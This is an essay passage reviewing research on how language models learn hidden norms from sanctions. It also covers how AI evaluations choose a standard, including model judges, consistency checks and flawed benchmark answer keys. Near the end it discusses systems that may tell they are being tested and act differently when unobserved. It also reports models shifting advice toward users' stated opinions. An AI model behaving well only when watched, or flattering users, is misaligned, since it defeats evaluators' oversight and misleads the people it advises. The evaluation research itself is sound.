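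### Inferring norms from compliance

An observer can sometimes infer a norm even if nobody ever breaks it. Oren and Meneguzzi (2020), in *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition*, describe an algorithm that looks for things people could usefully have done but did not do. For each journey or task that it observes, the algorithm works out the person's goal and then generates every other plan that would have achieved it. Let $D_r$ be the steps that the person took on occasion $r$, and let $A_r$ be the steps that appear only in the alternative plans. Leaving aside the fact that norms may apply only in certain contexts, the candidate obligations $O$ and prohibitions $F$ are

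$$O = \bigcap_r D_r \qquad\qquad F = \Big(\bigcup_r A_r\Big) \setminus \Big(\bigcup_r D_r\Big)$$

The algorithm treats a step as a candidate obligation if everybody took it, and as a candidate prohibition if it would have served somebody's purpose but nobody took it. Suppose twenty people travel from Aberdeen to Paris, some through Amsterdam and some through Dublin, although they could all have changed planes in London. The algorithm lists changing in London as possibly forbidden. If it had observed only one traveller, who went through Amsterdam, it would also have listed changing in Amsterdam as possibly compulsory. In an unpublished test on a simulated road network, Oren and Meneguzzi found many such false obligations when they had few observations.

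The method requires information about the travellers' goals and the routes open to them. It also assumes that they had no reason to avoid London other than a prohibition. If London was just more expensive, the algorithm would still list it as possibly forbidden, and Oren and Meneguzzi acknowledge that differences in cost can produce false results. The problem resembles that of the pedestrians who step back from the kerb because of the lorry, not because of a rule.

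The basic algorithm also assumes that nobody breaks a norm, so a single traveller who changes in London permanently removes the prohibition from the list. An extended version counts how often people avoided each step and how often they took it, and keeps the prohibition if the ratio of avoided to taken is above a chosen threshold. But the behavioural record doesn't determine the threshold. At the 20 mph sites in the British speed statistics, 24% of cars kept to the limit and 76% exceeded it, a ratio of 0.32. A threshold low enough to keep that speed limit would also keep "prohibitions" on many innocent things that most people do.

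### A community that stops answering

Sanctions could help a newcomer tell a norm from a shared preference if the newcomer connects each sanction with the behaviour that prompted it. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) tested this with a small community of language models that debate difficult multiple-choice questions. Two background agents always follow a norm that is hidden from the newcomer, a weaker model that benefits from seeing their reasoning. If the newcomer's message complies with the norm, the background agents share their answers. Otherwise, each replies only "No response."

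The researchers used 48 norms, such as including a tick, beginning with the invented word "gramblix", or writing "drendal" instead of "and". The norms are arbitrary so that a model cannot already know from its training which one to follow. Over 50 questions, the newcomer mostly watches at first, then takes part increasingly often.

A newcomer with only a record of its last ten debates rarely followed the norm, even when it ran on Claude Sonnet, a much stronger model, and its accuracy on the questions stayed below 30%. The researchers then added a "normative module", a separate model that edits the newcomer's messages before they are sent. The newcomer then followed the norm considerably more often, and the researchers conclude that learning a norm requires a mechanism of this kind.

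The prompts may explain part of the difference more simply. The newcomer is told to re-establish dialogue if others won't engage, but not that there is a hidden norm. Three of the four modules are told about the norm, and one is even told that it is a surface convention such as a required token or symbol. So the comparison partly measures how much it helps to know that there is a norm to look for.

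The module without that hint did best on average, following the norm about 61% of the time. It receives transcripts of the background agents' conversations and edits the newcomer's message to match their patterns, without stating a rule or comparing accepted messages with rejected ones. This works because the norm is a quirk of style that the background agents share, so a newcomer that imitates them well will comply without knowing which behaviour they enforce.

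A model that fails to comply may still have learned the norm. Modules averaged 61% when they only had to insert a symbol or phrase, but only 17% when the norm required an exact number of repetitions. Some of those failures may come from miscounting. Another module's editing instructions call for plain text with no special characters, which may explain some of its zero scores, since many of the norms require a symbol or an emoji.

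### Copying the quirks as well

Wynn and colleagues gave individual background agents habits that the community did not enforce, in order to separate mimicry from norm learning. For example, an agent might often use a star when the norm required only a lightning symbol. The newcomer could leave out the star and still get an answer.

The models copied the habits too, and those that followed the norm best generally copied the most. Modules that stated a rule often included the habits in it. One module correctly identified the lightning symbol but added that every response must contain a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish".

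The evidence to separate habits from rules was available. If one background agent uses a star and the other does not, but both take part in the debate, the star cannot be compulsory. A newcomer could also test this by leaving the star out. But a newcomer that copies everything will satisfy the norm, receive no sanction and never find out which parts of its behaviour mattered. When copying has no drawback, it is a sensible way to avoid exclusion, so it does not by itself show that the model has confused habits with rules.

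The researchers therefore gave the background agents long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet or setting out at least twelve numbered steps, and limited responses to 200 words, so that copying these habits would leave less room for the answer. They told the newcomer and its module about the limit. A newcomer that understood the norm should have dropped the long-winded habits and kept the symbol. But accuracy and norm-following both fell steeply with nearly every module and model. The strongest module model, Gemma 4 31B, lost more than half of its performance on each.

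Wynn and colleagues contrast this continued copying with the behaviour of Keupp's preschoolers, who copied less when copying had a drawback. The contrast is suggestive, but Wynn and colleagues infer the continued copying from the fall in the other two scores. Long sonnets could also have made the symbol harder to notice in the transcripts, which would lower norm-following even if the model did not write a sonnet itself.

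### Red crosses in a café

In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made the sanctions much easier to interpret. Their newcomer moves around a grid that represents a café and has errands to complete, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. The other agents wear shirts that show which of three social groups they belong to. Whenever anyone breaks a hidden norm, a red cross appears on that agent for one step. The newcomer can therefore link the sanction to a single move, whereas "No response." could be a reaction to anything in a whole message.

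The 50 norms cover who may enter or leave where, when agents may move, how they queue, and how they share seats and space. The newcomer has 200 steps to learn the norm and writes down its best guess after each step. It then attempts new errands with its final guess fixed. The researchers designed these errands so that the shortest route always breaks the norm. They report task success, which gives half credit for each of the two goals reached, and joint success, which requires reaching both goals without breaking the norm.

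| | Joint success | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 90.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 99.7% |
| Route planner that ignores the norm | 0.0% | 100.0% |

These results are for the café. In buildings the models had not seen before, Claude Opus 5 did only slightly worse, with 51.3% joint success. Since GPT-5.6 Sol succeeds about nine times in ten when it knows the norm, its main difficulty is learning the norm rather than obeying it. People can solve the task, but the human figure of 88% reflects the best performance on each of 25 norms, so it does not measure how well a typical person would do.

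Agents can also learn the wrong lesson from punishment alone. Li and colleagues trained simple reinforcement-learning agents on each norm for a million steps. Without penalties for breaches and collisions, one type of agent completed every errand in the café but achieved only 6.7% joint success. With penalties, its task success fell to 10.7% while its joint success rose only to 8.0%. In about a fifth of the tests it did nothing but wait, which avoids penalties but requires no knowledge of what the norm permits.

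### One hundred and seventy-three moves without a penalty

The models' guesses improved most after their own breaches, less after they saw others penalised, and hardly at all after they saw others comply. Yet compliance can be as informative as a breach when every breach is marked with a cross.

Six of the norms restrict which of the café's three doors agents may leave by, regardless of their social group. Three make one door compulsory (left, bottom or right), and the other three forbid one door. Suppose the newcomer knows that one of these six is in force. If someone leaves by the right door and gets a cross, three norms remain possible: the left door is compulsory, the bottom door is compulsory, or the right door is forbidden. If someone instead leaves by the left door without a cross, three norms also remain: the left door is compulsory, the bottom door is forbidden, or the right door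 is forbidden. If a second person then leaves by the bottom door, also without a cross, only "the right door is forbidden" is left, so the newcomer has identified the norm without seeing anyone break it.

This inference depends on the sanctions, even though nobody has received one. When every breach gets a cross, the lack of one shows that the act was permitted. If the newcomer could not see crosses, they could not tell whether the person who used the left door was breaking a rule.

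GPT-5.6 Sol failed to use this kind of evidence in a case that Li and colleagues call representative. At step 40 its belief was that agents must not move within six squares of someone from another group. By step 96 it had observed others make 173 such moves without a penalty, any one of which was enough to refute the belief. It revised the belief only when it received a cross itself.

The design of the memory may have contributed to this. The model's prompt includes the last ten steps and up to five earlier steps at which the model itself was penalised, but no lasting record of moves that went unpunished. Forgetting can't be the whole explanation, because 173 moves in 56 steps is about three per step, so the prompt always contained recent counterexamples. The finding about other agents' conduct also depends on how GPT-5.6 Sol scored the guesses. Human raters agreed with about 70% of a sample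 of its scores and disagreed with about 14%.

Most of the human participants said they had relied on watching others, or equally on that and on their own breaches. Training did not give a model the same ability. Li and colleagues trained a small model both to choose permitted moves and to judge other agents' moves, and its accuracy at judging rose from about 53% to 84%. But its joint success on norms absent from its training rose only from zero to 13.7%, and its guesses still barely changed when it watched others.

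A model may comply with a norm without identifying it correctly. Of the separate rules in Claude Opus 5's final guesses, 43% were spurious, meaning that nothing in the true norm implied them. For one norm about queueing, it described the queue correctly but added a required exit route and several areas to keep out of. A newcomer who follows these extra rules as well as the real one commits no breach, so the extra rules lower joint success only if they prevent the newcomer from finishing its errands.

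### Whether the models mistake habits for norms

Li and colleagues also gave their background agents an irrelevant habit. Depending on the norm, these agents either all left by the same door or moved and paused on alternate steps. GPT-5.6 Sol never identified the habit as the norm, and it kept a perfect score on six of the eight norms tested. This result seems to contradict the one about stars and sonnets.

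But it already had a perfect score on these eight norms. The test left out every case in which the learner had not worked out the real norm, which is when a habit is most likely to mislead it. On the other two norms, both forbidding the use of a door, its performance fell. In one of them, it took the pauses as evidence of rules about queueing and right of way, so the habit affected the norm it inferred without replacing it.

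The two studies also measured different things. Wynn and colleagues counted how often the newcomer copied a habit. In the café, a newcomer could copy the pauses and still score 100%, because pausing breaks none of the norms in that part of the test. The studies used different models too, and a red cross on a particular move makes it easier to tell which behaviour matters. So it is quite possible that GPT-5.6 Sol separates norms from habits better than the smaller models in the debates, but eight norms that it had already solved are not enough to show this.

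### Sanctions that are always right

In both studies, the experimenters chose the norm first and wrote a program that applied it. The café program calculates the sanction for each agent's move from the norm:

$$\text{sanction} = 1 - \text{permitted}$$

where "permitted" is 1 if the hidden norm allows the move and 0 if it does not. A red cross therefore appears on every breach and on nothing else. In the debates, likewise, the newcomer gets a refusal whenever its message fails the test for the norm. No sanction can be mistaken, so the regress that troubled Brandom, about what makes a sanction correct, never starts.

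The newcomer in the café therefore sees which of the observed moves were correct, as well as the moves themselves. It still has to work out what the same norm requires elsewhere, which is difficult because many norms can fit the same marked examples, but the program has already identified the breaches among the observed acts.

Li and colleagues define a norm as a public classification of behaviour, backed by sanctions. In their program, however, the norm does not depend on anyone's response. The other agents do not put the crosses on each other, and the norm would be the same if nobody ever broke it. The experiment therefore tests whether sanctions are good evidence of a norm, but not whether a community's norm consists in its sanctions.

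Sanctions in ordinary life are less reliable, but a learner can still use them if it knows how reliable they are. Suppose that permitted acts never attract a penalty, and that each breach attracts one with probability $h$, independently of the others. If a learner suspects that a rule exists and then sees $n$ acts that would break it go unpunished, the odds that the rule exists are multiplied by

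$$(1-h)^n$$

In the café $h$ is 1, so one unpunished act reduces the odds to zero. If observers caught only one breach in fifty, a single unpunished act would barely change the odds, but 173 of them would multiply the odds by about 0.03.

To estimate $h$, though, the learner has to know how many breaches there were. Suppose 30 drivers at the junction run the red light, and the police fine only the 2 who drove into traffic. If the norm is "stop unless the junction is clear", there were 2 breaches and the police caught both. If it is "stop at red", there were 30, and the police overlooked the 28 that endangered nobody. The acts and the fines are the same in both cases. A newcomer in the café could rule out the second case because the program never overlooks a breach, but someone watching real police would need to find out what they had overlooked.

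## What standard an AI evaluation applies when it scores outputs

The café program never missed a breach because the researchers had written the norm into it before anyone moved. Developers who test AI systems also have to get a standard of correctness from somewhere. Most of their tests are output-only evaluations, which score what a system produces and ignore how. This looks a lot like the behaviourist's mistake of letting the behaviour under judgment set its own standard, but is it the same mistake?

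Most AI evaluations score outputs against a standard that does not come from those outputs. Similarly, an examiner who marks only the final answers in an arithmetic test sees only her pupils' behaviour, but she marks it against arithmetic, in which 36 plus 18 is 54 whatever they write. In the notation used earlier, the pupils' answers are $B$, and $N$ comes from arithmetic.

Evaluators can also look inside a system and still have no standard for judging it. Suppose engineers record a model's internal activity and set an alarm to sound whenever it is unusual. They learn from the alarm only that something unusual has happened. Onnes (2022), in *Monitoring AI systems*, similarly distinguishes monitoring from anomaly detection, which banks use to spot card fraud. Anomaly detection methods build a description of normal behaviour from data and flag departures from it. If a bank's lending model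 has always treated some applicants unfairly, another unfair refusal counts as normal behaviour. Onnes concludes that people must give the monitor prescriptions, meaning instructions from outside the system about what its output should be.

### One answer marked five ways

Suppose a driver tells a chatbot that the limit on her street is 20 mph, the road is empty and she is late, then asks how fast she may drive. The chatbot says 25 is fine because most people do that and nobody gets fined for it. Developers could mark this answer in at least five ways, and the fifth has two versions. The marks below are invented but plausible.

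| Scoring design | Mark for "25 is fine" | What makes an answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key or program tests | Wrong | The figure in the key, copied from the speed limit |
| Written rubric | 2 points out of 3 | A list of points that somebody drew up |
| Human preference votes | 58 of 100 voters prefer it to "20" | What the voters like |
| Similarity to typical human answers | Nearly full marks | What most drivers say or do |
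| Model judge with a stated rule | Wrong | The rule |
| Model judge without a rule | 7 out of 10 | Whatever the judge's training has disposed it to favour |

The answer key doesn't depend on what any driver or chatbot does, provided that whoever wrote it copied the speed limit correctly. But it can only be used to check whether an answer matches. A correct answer with a false reason, such as "20, because engines explode at 21", would get full marks. Program tests work the same way. Developers run code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones, which leaves the code's behaviour on all other inputs unchecked. A program that computes quus instead of plus will pass every test that uses only numbers below 57.

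A scoring key can cover how a system reaches its goal as well as whether it gets there. Zhao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *NormAct*, built 550 simulated everyday scenes in which a planner could achieve its goal either acceptably or unacceptably, for example by using a crosswalk or by cutting across the road. One program checked whether the sequence of actions achieved the goal, and another checked whether it respected the norm. An early breach counted even if the scene ended well. When the instructions didn't mention the norm, planners across GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro achieved the goal in 67.4% of trials but complied with the norm in only 24.7%. Compliance rose when the instructions named the general kind of norm, and rose again when they stated the rule. The first program alone would not have detected the breaches. Even the second program's result doesn't show whether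 a planner used the crosswalk out of respect for the rule or because it was convenient.

The rubric in the example gives one point for saying that the limit applies on an empty road, one for giving a reason and one for not lecturing the driver. The chatbot's answer gets the last two, even though its reason is bad. Rubrics suit questions with no single right answer. *MoReBench* (Handoko, Siegel and Lee, 2026) describes a benchmark that uses expert-written rubrics to score models' moral reasoning. A rubric cannot reward a good point that its writer didn't think of. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) argues that this matters a great deal for MoReBench, because most moral problems involve a vast number of considerations. It also finds places where the rubric writers departed from the guidelines for writing them. It concludes that, after allowing for both problems, the same data show models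 to be significantly better at moral reasoning than people had believed.

That criticism makes sense only if the rubric itself can be wrong by the standard the guidelines set. Someone could then ask whether the guidelines are right, just as someone could ask whether Brandom's sanctions are correct. This regress is a problem only for someone who says that good reasoning is whatever the rubric rewards, not for someone who treats each standard as evidence of what good reasoning is.

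Preference votes are especially easy to mistake for a measure of moral quality, because the vote can look like a final verdict. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), people rated a language model's moral evaluations as better in quality than human-written ones, and the model's advantage was larger for serious moral wrongs than for breaches of convention. This shows what readers prefer. It would also show moral quality only if readers' preferences tracked it, and votes can't reveal a mistake that the voters share or enjoy.

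Similarity to typical human answers is the standard that comes closest to the behaviourist's mistake. It is independent of the chatbot but not of people, so it can show that the chatbot is wrong but not that people in general are. Most cars at the 20 mph sites in the British speed statistics exceeded the limit, so a test that rewarded typical conduct would reward advice to speed. Comparing a model's answers with human ones is a proper way to measure how closely the model resembles people. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (2025), for instance, starts from the Moral Machine experiment, which asked the public whom a driverless car should spare when its brakes fail and found clear patterns in the replies. The comparison becomes misleading if someone reports resemblance as correctness.

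*Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers that tested language models' moral competence and found that 52 compared the models' verdicts with a reference standard. Some took the standard from experts and others from crowd workers. The survey objects that reasonable people disagree about most complicated moral problems, so someone has to combine their judgments into one standard, and different ways of combining them give different standards. The result may not even be coherent. Suppose three annotators agree that a lie is wrong if and only if it is both harmful and avoidable. The first thinks a particular lie was both, the second thinks it was harmful but unavoidable, and the third thinks it was avoidable but harmless. By majority vote, the lie was harmful, avoidable and not wrong. Each annotator was consistent, but a model that matched the majority on all three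 questions would contradict itself.

### When a model does the marking

People can't read every output of a large test, so developers often have a language model score them. If they give this judge a rule, such as "mark the answer wrong if it recommends exceeding the limit", that rule is the standard. The judge may misapply the rule, and people can discover this by applying it to a sample of outputs themselves.

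Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, checked an AI judge against human raters. They had Gemini 3.1 Pro rate how strongly each piece of advice recommended an action, on a nine-point scale from "definitely do not do it" to "definitely do it". Two people rated a sample of 50 responses from each of four models. The judge gave exactly the same rating as the humans 86% of the time, and the two humans agreed with each other 94% of the time. The judge's agreement with the humans is good, but it only had to report what the advice recommended, which is much easier to check than whether the advice was right.

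In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) had agents sell products on social media, compete as chatbots or manage a fishery under written norms, such as a ban on deceptive claims about products. They used a small model, GPT-5 mini, to judge which agents had broken the norms, and treated its judgements as the ground truth for the rest of the experiment. When they compared it with a more expensive judge, GPT-5.4, the two agreed on 81–89% of agents, and GPT-5 mini found fewer violations in every setting. Ye and Steinhardt therefore call their violation rates conservative. This follows if GPT-5.4 is more accurate, which is likely, but agreement between two models from the same company cannot establish that. Language models often make the same mistakes, so a claim that both judges wrongly accepted as honest would count as agreement.

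A judge cannot misapply a rule if none has been stated. A developer who asks a model to score the speed advice out of ten gets a number that reflects the model's training, much of it on human writing and human preferences. Some of the 7 points may be for a friendly tone. Calling the 7 a mistake requires another standard, such as the law or someone's own opinion of good advice. The judge's marks may still be useful, just as an experienced examiner's impressions are useful before anyone writes a mark scheme. But if a developer defines quality as the judge's score, the judge becomes like Hart's scorer, and the score is whatever the judge announces.

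### Testing without an answer key

Software engineers faced the same difficulty long before language models. After running a program, a tester has to decide whether the result is right. Testers call whatever they use to decide this an oracle. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) defines the test oracle problem as the challenge of distinguishing a system's correct behaviour from potentially incorrect behaviour, given an input.

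In 1982, the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker called a program non-testable if it has no oracle (a means of checking its output), or if working out the correct output is too difficult in practice. People wrote many of these programs to find answers they didn't have. For example, an engineer simulates a new bridge in a gale because she doesn't already know how it will move. One can write a second program independently and compare the results, but as with two radiologists reading the same scan, disagreement shows only that at least one is wrong, and agreement doesn't prove that either is right.

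A written specification or a model of how the program should behave can serve as an oracle. Barr and colleagues observe that when neither is available, the last resort is a person who knows the unwritten expectations and norms. That person can also be wrong. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* treats oracles in general as heuristics, which are useful but sometimes lead testers to the wrong decision.

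Metamorphic testing is a partial remedy that needs no answer key. The tester checks whether several outputs are related as they should be. Suppose a program finds the shortest walking route between two places, on streets that people can walk in both directions. Nobody has measured the distance from the station to the museum, but it must equal the distance back. If the program gives 2.1 km one way and 2.4 km the other, at least one figure is wrong, though the tester doesn't know which. If it gives 2.4 km both ways, it passes the test, but both figures may still be wrong.

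### Consistency checks

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, apply this idea to AI systems that may be better than people at a task, so that no person can supply the key. A check has two parts. $P$ is a relation between inputs, and $Q$ is a relation that must then hold between the correct outputs. A model $f$ passes if

$$P(x_1, x_2, \dots) \implies Q\big(f(x_1), f(x_2), \dots\big)$$

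For example, a team can win a football World Cup only if it survives the group stage. If a model gives a team a 50% chance of winning and a 40% chance of surviving the group stage, at least one forecast is wrong. One can even say by how much. Let $a$ be the forecast for winning and $b$ the forecast for surviving, and let $p$ and $q$ be the correct probabilities. Since $p$ cannot exceed $q$,

$$|a-p| + |b-q| \;\ge\; a-b$$

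So the errors in the two forecasts add up to at least 10 percentage points, whatever the correct probabilities are. The error might be entirely in the first forecast, entirely in the second, or split between them.

Fluri and his colleagues found such contradictions even in Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than any human. In a position without pawns or castling, rotating or reflecting the board should not change the evaluation. But in 0.6% of 200,000 such positions, it changed the program's evaluation by more than 0.25, on a scale where −1 is a certain loss and 1 a certain win. In one game, the program gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move, then put the chance at 0% after Black played it. An amateur who couldn't beat the program can still see that one of those two evaluations was badly wrong.

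The 2023 language models in the study contradicted themselves much more often. The researchers counted a violation as strong if it exceeded 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Check | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite have probabilities that add up to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question leaves the forecast unchanged | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Forecasts for records and running totals move only one way over time | 42.0% | 16.0% |
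| Conditional probabilities obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The percentages are the share of test items with strong violations. Newer models would probably do better, as GPT-4 did better than its predecessor. But a model that improves on one check may not improve on others. When the researchers prompted GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, strong violations fell to 2.9% on the first check but rose to 17.3% on the rewording check.

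Consistency checks take their standard from outside the behaviour they test. Probability theory is the standard when a check compares forecasts for an event and its opposite, and the rules of chess are the standard when it compares evaluations of a position and its rotated version. Other checks depend on someone's judgment. The researchers used GPT-4 to reword some of the forecasting questions and then removed bad paraphrases by hand, because the check works only if both versions ask the same thing. In another experiment, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether 1,560 suspects should get bail. In 78 cases it refused bail but would have granted it if the suspect's record had been worse. Logic alone doesn't rule this out, but it contradicts the principle that a worse record should never help a suspect. That principle is hard to dispute, but it comes from a view about justice rather than from the model's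 decisions.

Passing the checks proves very little. A forecaster that gave every event a probability of 50% would satisfy the first, second and fourth checks but would be useless. Fluri and his colleagues acknowledge that finding no violations does not show that there are no mistakes.

### Consistency where there may be no single right answer

Tennant and colleagues judged moral advice by its consistency. They took 200 dilemmas from MoReBench, each with one consideration for an action and one against, and ran 48,000 simulated conversations with Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro. They varied details they regard as morally irrelevant: the order of the two considerations, whether the user mentioned them together or one at a time, whether the user had already stated an opinion, and whether the user also talked about the weather.

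The weather made no difference. Reversing the order of the considerations flipped the recommendation for or against the action in 13–22% of cases, depending on the model. Spreading the considerations over several messages instead of one changed the verdict in 10–24% of cases. The models tended to favour whichever consideration came last. Three of the four also moved towards the user's stated opinion, by up to 6.5% of the scale on average, while Claude did not move significantly.

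According to Tennant and colleagues, a model that changes its verdict in this way has made a mistake just as surely as one that answers 4 to 3 + 1 and 5 to 1 + 3. The comparison is too strong. Addition has one right answer, and Fluri and colleagues likewise assume that a correct output exists even if nobody knows it, but Tennant and colleagues chose their dilemmas because reasonable people could disagree about them. If both courses of action are permissible, a model that recommends one and later the other may have given acceptable advice both times. It would be unreliable, which is a real fault in an adviser, but neither verdict would necessarily be wrong.

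The other reason is that the order of a conversation, unlike the order of a sum, can carry information. A user who hears some advice and then writes "but my sister would be hurt" may be signalling that this matters most to her. Tennant and colleagues acknowledge in a note that users may bring up later considerations to persuade the model. Their check relies on the order carrying no such message. That is reasonable in an experiment that reverses the order mechanically, but the model has no way to distinguish the experiment from a real conversation. As with Sen's dinner guest and the last apple, whether two situations count as the same depends on which differences one thinks matter.

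### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Suppose a pupil simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the two sixes, an invalid method that happens to give the right answer. The same method works for 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98, so he would get full marks on a test made up of these four fractions. The examiner's standard is sound and she marks every answer correctly, but she would be mistaken to infer from his marks that he can simplify fractions.

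*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes moral performance, the ability to produce morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, the ability to produce them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. A model that advises against a lie because it has seen the same textbook case and its approved answer shows moral performance but not moral competence. The philosopher Joshua May, a co-author, told UAB Reporter (2026) that "you can perform well but not understand", and that claims about models' moral expertise presume a capacity that nobody yet has tests for.

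Haas and her colleagues question whether good answers show competence, since a system can give them without it, whereas Cohen used the term to excuse bad answers as slips by competent people.

Existing tests are poorly suited to telling the two apart. In the survey by Snoswell and colleagues, all but one of the 69 papers scored models on their verdicts. Nearly all of them gave the model a short story in which someone had already picked out the morally important facts, which the survey compares to doing 99% of the work for it. *Discerning What Matters*, by Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, instead buried the important facts among irrelevant details in new scenarios, and several models did worse than people at finding them. A high score on stories without such details may therefore measure something narrower than the moral competence the papers set out to evaluate.

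About half of the surveyed papers asked models for their reasons. But those reasons are also outputs, and a model may produce a respectable argument that had nothing to do with its verdict. None of the 69 papers investigated whether the stated reasons were the real ones. The conversations about dilemmas suggest that this is a serious gap. Tennant and colleagues used a model judge to detect language that justified what the user already wanted to do, and found more of it when the user had stated an opinion, especially in the very next reply. Grading the quality of a model's argument won't reveal whether the model would have argued just as well for the opposite conclusion.

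### Whether enough varied tests can separate them

The pupil's trick succeeds only because the examiner chose unlucky fractions. Leaving out zeros, there are 729 fractions of two-digit numbers in which the top number ends in the digit that begins the bottom number. Crossing out the shared digit gives the right value for 13 of them, nine of which, such as 22/22, equal 1. If the examiner adds a fifth question at random from the 729, she has a 98% chance of exposing him without looking at his working. More generally, two methods that differ in a way that matters will usually give different answers somewhere, so a sufficiently varied test can distinguish them by outputs alone.

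Haas and her colleagues propose tests of this kind. As UAB Reporter describes them, the tests would use cases unlike any that the models could have memorised, repeat each case with different wording and formats, and change details one at a time. Deceiving one's spouse is usually wrong, but a competent model should recognise that it may be fine as part of planning a surprise party, and should not change its answer because the deceit happens on a Tuesday rather than a Monday. The proposal to go beyond performance therefore still relies only on outputs, but it uses a pattern across many of them that mere performance would be unlikely to produce.

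This seems to me the right way to treat the evidence — but it depends on a prior list of what is relevant.

Arithmetic determines which answers about fractions are correct, but the person who designs a test of moral questions has to decide which answers count as correct, and people disagree. Tennant and colleagues gave models new reasons for or against an action partway through a conversation. In dilemmas about risky conduct by AI agents, Claude became more cautious when it received a reason against acting but changed little when it received a reason in favour. That could be a failure to respond to relevant considerations, or a sound judgment that the reasons in favour were not good enough to justify the risk. Both readings fit the same outputs, so choosing between them requires a view about how much the reasons should weigh.

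Some differences in method are also hard to detect by testing. An adviser who is honest only for fear of discovery will give the same advice as a sincerely honest one whenever discovery is possible. An examiner can ask the adviser what to do in a case where nobody would ever find out, but she cannot observe what the adviser does when unobserved. If a system can tell that it is being tested, more tests of the same kind do not solve this problem, and evidence about how the system works would help more.

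### Conforming to a norm and taking part in it

*Norm Participation Grounds Language* (Schlangen, 2022) argues that even a very accurate system may lack norm participation, which is treating a norm as a reason that people can ask for, offer and challenge. The paper distinguishes this from norm conformance, which is acting in accordance with a norm. A captioning program that outputs "there is a tiger" for pictures of tigers conforms to a norm of English. When a person says the same thing to a friend, the friend can object that the animal is a leopard, because tigers have stripes and leopards have spots. The speaker can then accept the correction, dispute it, or question the friend's authority.

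Schlangen considers the objection that a sufficiently accurate program would never need correcting, and its conformance would be indistinguishable from participation. He replies that this assumes a single correct set of norms that the program could find in its training data, and he doubts that one exists outside a few fields with authoritative classifications. Gardeners, for example, disagree about which plants are weeds. In 1893 the United States Supreme Court ruled that tomatoes were vegetables for tax purposes, although botany favours fruit. A program that matched every existing label would still have had no part in settling that dispute.

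His reply works against a program that only attaches labels. It is weaker against current chatbots, which produce reasons on request and revise their answers when users object. Developers can also test those abilities through outputs, by objecting to correct and incorrect answers and checking which ones the model changes. The models that drifted towards the user's opinion would do badly on this test, because someone who abandons a good reason under mild pressure barely treats it as a reason.

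But participation also includes taking responsibility for what one says, which no test of outputs could measure. On Schlangen's account, a speaker who calls an animal a tiger commits herself to its being one, and has to answer for it if she is wrong. He argues that a program cannot do this, because it cannot suffer the consequences, so the organisation that deploys it must take on its commitments. If the driver follows the chatbot's advice and is fined for doing 25, a better answer key would show that the advice was wrong, but she would still need someone to hold responsible for it.

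## Audits of AI benchmarks whose answer keys were wrong

People write answer keys, so a key can be wrong. SVAMP is a set of school arithmetic problems that developers have used to test language models. In one problem, someone has 28 cookies, divided equally among 14 bags, and 86 candies. The question is how many bags of cookies there are. The right answer is 14, but the answer in the key is 2, which is the number of cookies in each bag.

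In another test question, someone stirred their coffee with a pen and regretted doing so "because it got full of ink". The model must say whether "it" means the pen or the coffee. The answer is the coffee, but most of the models tested in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) got this wrong.

In both cases, the record shows that strong models' answers differed from the key. The key was wrong in the question about cookies, but the models were wrong in the one about coffee. The only way to tell whether the key or the models are wrong is to read the question.

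Vendrow and colleagues examined samples from fifteen older benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing models. They gave each question to several leading models and inspected by hand every question where at least one model's answer differed from the key. They then corrected the wrong keys and removed the badly written questions. They found flaws in 27 (9%) of the 300 questions they checked in GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school problems. In one, a farmer's ten stalls became twenty halfway through. In reading comprehension sets, more than 30% of the questions were flawed. One of them asked, "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?", because a worker had changed "is" to "isn't" to make it unanswerable.

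Flawed questions and keys accounted for more than half of the models' failures on most of the fifteen benchmarks, so developers were partly right when they tended to dismiss the last few per cent of failures as noise in the key. But even after the cleaning, no model got every question right on most of the tasks. The researchers also call their count of flaws a lower bound, because they never inspected a question on which every model gave the keyed answer. Their method therefore misses any error that the key shares with all the models, just as comparing radiologists' readings misses an error they all make on the same X-ray.

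*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes a smaller check with a stricter criterion. It tested models on statistics exams, flagged every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly according to the key, and compared the flagged questions with the original exam papers. The keyed answers to two questions in a high school exam were wrong. One listed three sampling methods with the first two in the wrong order. The other flagged questions were hard, needed a picture, or referred to another question that the models could not see.

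### Choosing questions because models fail them

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 questions designed to be too hard for the best models of the time. Its developers admitted a question only if those models failed it, according to Ríos (2025) in *About accuracy in Humanity’s Last Exam*. This is a sensible way to find hard questions, but it also selects questions with wrong answer keys.

Suppose that people submit 1,000 questions, of which 50 have wrong keys, and the exam keeps only the questions that models fail. The models answer 80% of the 950 sound questions correctly, so they fail 190. They are also marked wrong on all 50 questions with wrong keys, because the correct answers don't match the keys. The exam then contains 240 questions, and the share with wrong keys has risen from 5% to 21%. If the models could answer 95% of the sound questions, the share would rise to about half.

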